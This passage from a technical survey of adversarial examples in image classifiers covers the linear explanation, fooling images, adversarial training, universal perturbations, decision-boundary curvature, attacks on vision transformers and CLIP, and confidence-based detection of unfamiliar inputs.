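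Tanay and Griffin themselves attribute adversarial examples to a tilted decision boundary. Real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A boundary can tilt far in such a direction without changing the label of any training image, but it then passes very close to all of them. On this account, vulnerability depends on what the classifier has learned about these directions. Strong regularisation, such as heavy weight decay, reduces the tilt in linear classifiers.

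*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) kept the linear explanation but corrected its estimate of how the effect grows with image size. The formula $εmn$ grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays the same as images get larger. In practice, designers give units with more inputs smaller starting weights, typically of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep activations from growing. The change in activation from an aligned perturbation then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

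For 150,528 inputs, random starting weights of this kind have an average size of about 0.002 rather than 0.01, so the aligned change is about 2.2 rather than 10.5. But the unit's original activation is also small, typically no larger than 1 for images of any size with values between −1 and 1. With random weights, the change therefore grows relative to the original activation as images get larger, contrary to Tanay and Griffin's objection.

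Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that almost all standard feedforward architectures show the $\sqrt{n}$ growth before training. In their experiments it persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation. They also found that gradients differed strikingly in size between training and test images, and suggested that networks may revert to something like their untrained behaviour outside the training set.

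Near-linearity explains why a fast one-step attack works so often, but it does not account for every adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which would not be possible in a linear model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which traces the vulnerability to patterns in the data, adds that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

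### A theorem for untrained convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Mathematicians first proved that small adversarial perturbations exist in random fully connected networks, where every unit has its own weight for every input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extended this result to random convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They showed that a single gradient step changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For an input $x$ with $d$ values, most of them not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so its size relative to the image shrinks toward zero as $d$ grows. The step cannot be much shorter, because even one random linear unit requires a step of that order.

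The proof shows that the network is nearly linear over the distance that matters. The network gives a single number, whose sign is its answer. With high probability:

- the output is at most some constant $a$;
- its gradient has a length of at least $C$;
- within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient is at least $2C/3$ long everywhere in that region. Following it downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ lowers the output by at least $4a/3$. Since the output started at $a$ or less, it must change sign.

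The theorem applies to two-class networks with random Gaussian weights, as they are before training. The number of layers must stay fixed as the image grows, and layers may not widen much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU (it replaces negative values with zero). Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU.

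The theorem also does not cover photographs of realistic size. The constants in the proof require thousands of values at each position of the input, whereas a colour photograph has three. For a network with one convolutional layer, the same constants allow a step of up to about 15,000, while an image of 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The result supports the linear account of how vulnerability scales and shows that vulnerability can arise without training, but it does not establish how large a perturbation a trained classifier can withstand.

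### Confidence on meaningless inputs

The linear explanation also implies that classifiers can be confident about inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. If a classifier is linear, with no constant terms, making an input ten times larger makes the gaps between the logits ten times larger. Its confidence therefore rises with distance from the origin, as researchers later proved for a broad family of networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using what they called rubbish inputs, with every value drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. The table compares the results with those for FGSM, with the average confidence on errors in brackets.

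| Classifier | Data | Error under FGSM | Error on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers, softmax | MNIST | 99.9% (79.3%) | 59.8% (70.8%) |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 89.4% (97.6%) | 98.35% (92.8%) |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 87.15% (96.6%) | 93.4% (84.4%) |
| RBF network, no hidden layers | MNIST | 55.4% (1.2%) | 0% |

The RBF network is the best evidence in the table for a common cause. Its response weakens as inputs move away from its stored points, and its confidence was low on both kinds of input. But it was a weak classifier, with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with the same property, but those that resisted perturbations did badly even on their training data.

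The noise was also an extreme test, because about two thirds of the values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that valid digit images use. As vectors, these inputs are about as long as a completely white image. The result agrees with the prediction that confidence rises far from the data, but it is weak evidence about how classifiers respond to unfamiliar photographs. The linear account does not explain why the maxout network did so much worse on noise than the classifier with no hidden layers.

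A further experiment suggests that false confidence on one type of input can be fixed separately. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without losing accuracy on digits, but one gradient step away from the noise was enough to fool it again.

### Fooling images

In the same month, Nguyen and colleagues published their fooling images, although they had hoped that their search would produce recognisable pictures.

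Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability, so a mutated copy of one class's image can become the best image for another.

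Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes the coordinates of a pixel and computes its colour, using functions such as sines and Gaussians. A mutation can alter the whole picture, and the images tend to have symmetries and repeated patterns. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to produce recognisable pictures, by selecting images they liked as the parents of the next generation.

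With the direct encoding, each run took fewer than 50 generations to find, for every digit, static that an MNIST classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterned images reached that confidence within 200 generations.

The AlexNet network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in static was only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of them. For patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Most of the static fell short of near certainty even though the search had optimised it for confidence, so this network did not respond with near certainty to every input far from its training data.

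Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that an image needs only a few features that distinguish its class from others, and not the object's overall structure, to be assigned to that class. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the repetition had raised it.

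A classifier trained to separate classes divides the entire space of images into regions, and the region for "baseball" may be far larger than the part that real baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high probability without resembling a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues thought that a model that also learned $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, might be harder to fool, but such models could not yet handle ImageNet.

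Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that the search was needed, at least for small images. On CIFAR-10 they started from Gaussian noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen class, which worked 75.3% of the time on average. They argued that the patterns came from the encoding and that classifiers did not need them. They were right about digits, where static worked just as well. On ImageNet, however, the difference between 21.59% and 88.11% suggests that the patterns did matter.

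Some fooling images worked on more than one network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of each other's patterned images. But both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%, so extreme confidence was often specific to the network the search had targeted. The rate of agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet was about 20%.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

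Nguyen and colleagues found that training a classifier to put fooling images in a class of their own did not stop their search from producing new ones. They added 6,000 patterned fooling images to MNIST as an eleventh class, retrained the network and ran the search again. It still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the cycle 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, with the same result each time.

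The remedy seemed to work on ImageNet. Adding a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence that a new search could achieve from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

They then gave the retrained network 70 images from Picbreeder that people could recognise. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on any Picbreeder images. The network had apparently learned to recognise pictures from this kind of encoding, rather than pictures that show none of its classes. They did not report whether it would also resist static or images made with gradients.

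### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a similar remedy for perturbed familiar images, but each image keeps its correct label instead of going into a new class. FGSM requires little enough computation to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits perturbed against the current network. A maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with two types of random noise of the same size hardly helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

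A low error rate under FGSM does not guarantee resistance to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and have no resistance to attacks with several steps. They proposed training against the worst perturbation within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

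$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss $L$. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss on average. If the loss were low for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within the limit could succeed on it. The average is over labelled familiar images, so the objective doesn't constrain how a CIFAR-10 classifier responds to a picture of a mushroom.

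Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss instead of descending it:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
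4. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of steps.

For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack can therefore move a red value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. The value might start at 123 and rise to 125 and then 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the value falls to 126. FGSM would have moved it straight from 120 to 112 or 128, using the gradient at the original image, which may differ from the gradient at the new one.

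The search could get stuck at a poor perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The defence needs large networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered images. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the best network had an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

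### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. If a more specialised attack reduces accuracy further, RobustBench lists the lower figure. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
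|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

AutoAttack found only slightly more errors in Mądry et al.'s network than PGD had, which supports their conjecture about gradient-based attacks. The highest-ranked classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a much larger network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. A modified version called MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) reduced this to 73.10%.

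Progress on the ranking appears to have stalled. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the ranking's newest classifiers still dated from 2024. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the best robust classifier had an accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack. It labelled 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, since robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same design.

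The ceiling for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is probably below 100%, because some perturbations of 8/255 also mislead people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a small test of human participants and GPT-4 on the 2,629 images that the highest-ranked classifier got wrong under attack. The participants and GPT-4 all did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If people got the other 7,371 altered images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, roughly 17 points above the classifier's.

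## 2016 and 2017: one perturbation that misleads a classifier on most images

The attacks of 2013 and 2014 computed a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can change the labels a classifier assigns to most photographs. An attacker can compute this pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each new image.

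A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\left[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $x$ is a natural image drawn at random and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. The first condition limits the size of the perturbation $v$ to $\xi$. The second requires the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, to be at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a number, not a perturbation. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the same $v$ has to change the labels of at least 80% of images.

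### Building the perturbation one image at a time

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build $v$ from a set of sample images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and add $v$. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. If it has not, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i + v$ over the decision boundary.
4. Add the push to $v$. If the result is larger than $\xi$, project it back to the nearest perturbation within the limit.
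5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

With an ℓ∞ limit, the projection in step 4 works as in PGD. With an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks the whole vector to the permitted length.

Step 3 is the same problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved with L-BFGS. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a faster method that some of them had developed earlier. It treats the logits as linear around the current image, calculates where the nearest boundary would be, moves there and repeats until the label changes. For example, if the top logit leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by 0.04 per unit of distance, the boundary should be about 50 units away.

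To see how the pushes combine, suppose there are three images and the perturbation $v$ has only two entries, $a$ and $b$. The first image changes its label once $a$ reaches 3, the second once $b$ reaches 2, and the third once $a+b$ reaches 7. The algorithm first adds (3, 0) to change the first image's label. This doesn't change the second image's label, so the algorithm adds (0, 2) and $v$ becomes (3, 2). The sum $a+b$ is now 5, and the shortest push that brings it to 7 is (1, 1). The result, (4, 3), has a length of 5 and changes all three labels.

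If the ℓ2 limit were 4.5, the projection would shrink (4, 3) to (3.6, 2.7). The first two images would still have new labels, but the vector's entries would add up to only 6.3, so the third image would get its old label back. Further passes would leave the fooling rate at two thirds, because no vector of length 4.5 has entries that add up to more than 6.4.

The algorithm stops at the first perturbation that is good enough, so it does not look for the smallest one. The result also depends on the order in which it processes the images. For GoogLeNet, five orders gave perturbations that looked similar but were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 (identical directions would give 1).

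### Results on six ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They limited the size of the perturbations to 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values from 0 to 255. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. The perturbations were hard to see in most of their examples.

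| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the 10,000 images used for the computation were at most about two and a half percentage points higher, so the perturbations worked nearly as well on new photographs. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of validation labels. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes later methods that use no images. Some of these search for a pattern that disturbs the features in several layers of the network at once.

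The perturbations also transferred between networks. In the next table, each column shows how a perturbation computed for one network performed on all six networks, with the ℓ∞ limit of 10.

| Tested on | Made for CaffeNet | Made for VGG-F | Made for VGG-16 | Made for VGG-19 | Made for GoogLeNet | Made for ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 71.8% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% | 46.3% |
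| VGG-F | 74.0% | 93.7% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 39.9% | 42.1% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 47.0% |
| VGG-19 | 39.9% | 42.1% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 47.7% | 48.4% | 56.5% | 53.6% | 78.9% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 48.0% | 47.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but no rate fell below 39%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could use the VGG-19 perturbation and expect to change more than half of the labels. But all six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the table does not show whether a perturbation would transfer to a network trained on other photographs.

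### Dominant labels

The algorithm does not target a particular wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of the labels GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images, with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if most images of class $i$ received label $j$. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed to the same label, so images from many different classes received one of a few dominant labels.

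Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image. Nguyen and colleagues explained fooling images in a similar way. If this explanation is right, pictures of unlisted objects might also receive the dominant labels more often than chance would predict. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test this. Their graph shows only how the labels of photographs from known classes change when one particular perturbation is added.

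### Retraining and filtering

Training on perturbed images gave limited protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through its data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before. When they repeated the process with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%. Further repetitions never brought it below 76.2%.

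Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a second network in front of an unchanged classifier. This network learns to alter a perturbed image so that the classifier gives it the same label as the clean original. A separate detector examines what the network has changed. If the detector finds signs of a perturbation, the classifier receives the altered image. Otherwise, it receives the input unaltered. They report success rates of up to 97.5% on new images and new perturbations. They also advise keeping the added network secret, because an attacker who had it could compute gradients through both networks and find stronger perturbations, though they expect the detector to catch these more easily.

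### Shared directions near different images

On CaffeNet, random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried an adversarial perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet image. All of these changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation at comparable sizes.

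Random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical image. As with the MNIST digits of 2013, noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that works, where $d$ is the number of colour values (here $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 388). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not state the length of the shortest perturbation, but dividing 20,000 by 388 gives about 50. The table compares the three lengths, and its last two columns give each one as a typical change per colour value and as a share of an average image's norm, which is about 50,000.

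| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | Typical change per value (0 to 255) | Share of image norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest for one image | about 50 | 0.13 | 0.1% |
| Universal | 2,000 | 5 | 4% |
| Random noise that fools most images | about 20,000 | 52 | 40% |

A universal perturbation is thus about 40 times as long as one made for a single image, but only a tenth as long as the noise. If the directions the boundary faces near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as the noise. These directions must therefore be related.

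To compare the decision boundary near different images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary from each of many validation images. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, so it gives the boundary's normal near that image. They scaled all the normals to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell faster than they would for unrelated normals, which means that relatively few directions account for most of the normals.

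They then picked a random vector with a norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It changed the labels of 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random vector did.

A rough calculation reproduces this figure. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 extends about 2,000 / √100 = 200 units along any given direction. A typical image needs only 50 units to cross the nearest boundary, so the vector is usually long enough, but about half the time it points away from that boundary. If the boundaries were flat and their normals lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, the vector would carry about 40% of typical images over the nearest boundary. In the full space, a random vector of the same length extends only about 5 units along a given direction, so the 10% of images that it fooled were presumably much closer to a boundary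 than most.

The universal perturbation does better because the algorithm picks a good direction instead of a random one. Thousands of images share a small set of directions, and a few hundred normals already reveal much of that set, which helps explain why 500 images are enough for a partial effect.

### Curved boundaries

Flat boundaries explain only part of the effect. If a flat boundary separates cats from dogs, a vector that pushes cats across it pushes dogs further into their own side, so it can fool the classifier on only one of the two classes. This limit matters less with 1,000 classes, because one vector can push images from all the other classes towards the same label.

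In a follow-up paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how far flat boundaries could explain the results. They avoided the problem of the two sides by counting an image as fooled if either adding or subtracting $v$ changes its label. Take the distance from each image to the boundary as 1, and suppose that all the normals lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. They proved that some vector of length at most

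$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

then fools at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. For deep networks, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes. With $m$ at 1,000 and δ at 0.2, the formula gives 261, or about 13,000 if the actual distance to the boundary is 50. Since 2,000 was enough in practice, even with a single sign, the flat model does not account for how small universal perturbations are.

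Their second model lets the boundary curve around the image, like the inside wall of a sphere. Someone standing 50 units from a flat wall can walk parallel to it forever without reaching it. If the wall bends inwards, a sideways walk in either direction ends at the wall. For a circular wall of radius $R$ and a starting distance $r$, the sideways distance is

$$\sqrt{2Rr - r^2}$$

If $r$ is 50 and the radius is 40,000, the sideways distance is 2,000, the length of the universal perturbation. The radius is illustrative, not measured, but it shows that a gentle curve is enough for a perturbation of this length to reach the boundary. If the boundary near most images curves inwards along the same direction, a push along that direction can mislead the classifier on most images, including those whose boundary normals have nothing in common.

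The corresponding theorem again sets the distance to the boundary at 1. It assumes a space of $m$ dimensions in which, for nearly every image, the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along most directions. Some vector of length at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\kappa^{-1} + \kappa^{-1/2}$$

is then a universal perturbation. The second term is essentially the sideways distance from the example. The first allows for vectors that also point slightly away from the boundary, and it shrinks as $m$ grows.

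To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images for LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged these measurements to find the directions with the strongest shared curvature, then drew random vectors from the space spanned by those directions. The vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well, and vectors from the space of normals did worse. This was an easier test than the one on ImageNet, because the random vectors were a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool the network on most images, while the universal perturbation on ImageNet was a tenth as long as such noise.

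They also plotted slices of the boundary for LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions but curved strongly inwards along universal perturbations that the 2016 algorithm had found, although that algorithm does not use curvature.

The curved space contains many nearly perpendicular directions, which explains why a network retrained to resist ten perturbations remains vulnerable to others. Different networks also share part of this space, which would explain why perturbations transfer between them. VGG-16's decision boundary was also mostly curved along directions computed on CaffeNet.

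In the 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast their account with the view that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable. The two are compatible, because a network can be almost linear over the length of a single-image perturbation and clearly curved over the much greater length of a universal one. A decision boundary with a radius of curvature of 40,000 departs from a straight line by only 0.03 units over a distance of 50, the length of a single-image perturbation, but by 50 units over a distance of 2,000.

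*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that an image's vulnerability depends on its distance to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. High curvature therefore does not make a classifier easy to attack in general. In trained networks, the directions in which the boundary is highly curved are also the vulnerable ones, but this is an observation about those networks that needs a separate explanation.

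In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) computed curved directions separately for each class and found that a single direction could push most images into that class. In a CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern to a deer changed the label to "frog", and the same pattern worked on most other images. Subtracting it often had the same effect, as expected from the curvature. This helps explain dominant labels, since some directions in image space raise the score of one class almost regardless of the picture.

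The network also relies on these directions to classify ordinary images. Jetley and colleagues found that suppressing its response to them reduced its accuracy. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed that suppressing the shared curved directions was the key to making classifiers robust. If Jetley and colleagues are right, that would remove part of what the network uses to recognise objects. Later researchers developed this idea into the view that universal perturbations are features in their own right.

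### Label changes and confidence

The fooling rate compares the new label with the classifier's earlier label, not with the correct one. If the classifier had mistaken a wolf for a husky and the perturbation changes the label to wolf, the image still counts as fooled. A change from one breed of dog to another counts as much as a change from a dog to a truck. A fooling rate of 80% therefore does not mean accuracy falls by 80 points.

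Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave no confidence values in 2016, and their algorithm does not imply any. Each extra push takes one image just over the boundary, where the top two classes have nearly equal scores. Later pushes may move the same image much further into the wrong class or bring it back. Jetley and colleagues' measurements suggest that confidence depends on the length of the push. As they moved images further along a curved direction, the favoured class's score eventually exceeded all the others.

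The 2016 experiments used ImageNet photographs and a few pictures taken with a phone, but no images chosen because they showed none of the 1,000 classes. The results show that the decision boundaries near familiar images share a common structure. Liang and colleagues cited the experiments for the claim that classifiers are falsely confident on irrelevant inputs, but the experiments give no direct evidence of this.

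### Vision transformers and CLIP

The networks of 2016 were all convolutional. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from all of them. Attack methods have changed too. Instead of pushing one image at a time over the boundary, most now adjust the perturbation by gradient steps that raise the average loss over batches of images:

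$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label that the network $f$ gives to the unaltered image. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly altered both the images and the network's weights before each step to strengthen the original labels, making the network harder to fool. With the old ℓ∞ limit of 10, their perturbations fooled five convolutional networks on 92.9% to 98.4% of ImageNet validation images. For VGG-16 the rate was 98.4%, compared with 78.3% in 2016, so the earlier rate was limited more by the search method than by the network's robustness.

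The gain was largest with little data. From 500 images, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.1% on GoogLeNet. Their own run of the 2016 algorithm reached 15.9% from 500 images, where the original paper reported more than 30%, and 55.0% from 10,000 images, where it reported 78.9%. They do not explain the difference.

Vision transformers are also vulnerable when the attacker computes the perturbation on the target network itself. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports fooling rates of 92.5%, 83.5% and 85.6% on three sizes of the DeiT transformer, compared with 96.4% on the convolutional ResNet-50. The rate also depends on the attack, since an older method reached only 69.3% on the largest DeiT. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found rates of around 90% for both transformers and convolutional networks when the perturbation was computed on the target, but transformers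 were clearly more resistant to perturbations computed on other networks.

Perturbations still transfer only partly between convolutional networks and transformers. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, perturbations computed on four transformers fooled the five convolutional networks on 39.5% to 54.6% of images on average. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes in its literature review that perturbations computed on convolutional networks are still known to be weak against transformers.

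One way around this is to compute the perturbation on many networks at once. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, did so for CLIP, a type of model that learns from pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image and a set of descriptions, such as "an image of a cat", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then labels the image with the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. The attack looks for a perturbation that makes the embedding of an altered image as different as possible from the original's.

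Huang and colleagues collected 64 CLIP image encoders, the networks that produce the image embeddings. At each step they updated the perturbation against 16 of these, favouring the ones it had fooled least. They then tested a single perturbation, with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255, on nine other encoders. They measured the share of its original accuracy that each encoder lost, rather than the fooling rate. The average loss on ImageNet was 63.4%, which would take an encoder from 70% accuracy to about 26%. Across eight datasets the average loss was 75.6%.

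A perturbation computed on one encoder reduced ImageNet accuracy by 31.2%, and a perturbation computed from a pool of 16 encoders reduced it by 56.0%. Perturbations from convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, but those from transformers also worked against convolutional encoders.

Huang and colleagues also optimised the perturbation towards a description they had chosen, and the unseen encoders matched an average of 57.2% of ImageNet images to that description. Untargeted perturbations often looked to people like buildings mixed with scraps of text, but CLIP encoders matched them to unrelated concepts, such as cheese.

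The untargeted perturbation also worsened the output of larger systems that use a CLIP-type encoder to answer questions or write captions. On one standard set of photographs, it lowered the caption scores of two such systems, BLIP2 and LLaVA, by 64.1% and 29.6% respectively. It also reduced accuracy by 89.4% on images of German traffic signs, which are quite unlike the ImageNet photographs used to compute it. For each dataset, the encoder could choose from a list that included the correct description, so these tests do not cover pictures that match none of the options.

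## 2016 to 2018: using confidence to spot unfamiliar inputs

By 2016, experiments with noise and fooling images had shown that classifiers can assign near-certain confidence to images with no recognizable object. Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that confidence can still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs if it is usually lower on them than on familiar ones. Their detector flags an input if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Later papers call its score the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and use it as the baseline for other detectors.

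### Testing the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and measured how well confidence separated test images from unfamiliar ones. For the unfamiliar images, they gave the CIFAR classifiers random noise and photographs of scenes. They gave the MNIST digit classifier handwritten characters, printed letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of noise.

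| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Greyscale photographs | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
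| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

Every AUROC is far above chance, even where the average confidence is around 90%. The method was weaker on a text task. When it used the confidence of a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text to tell words in blogs from words in newspapers, the AUROC was only 61%.

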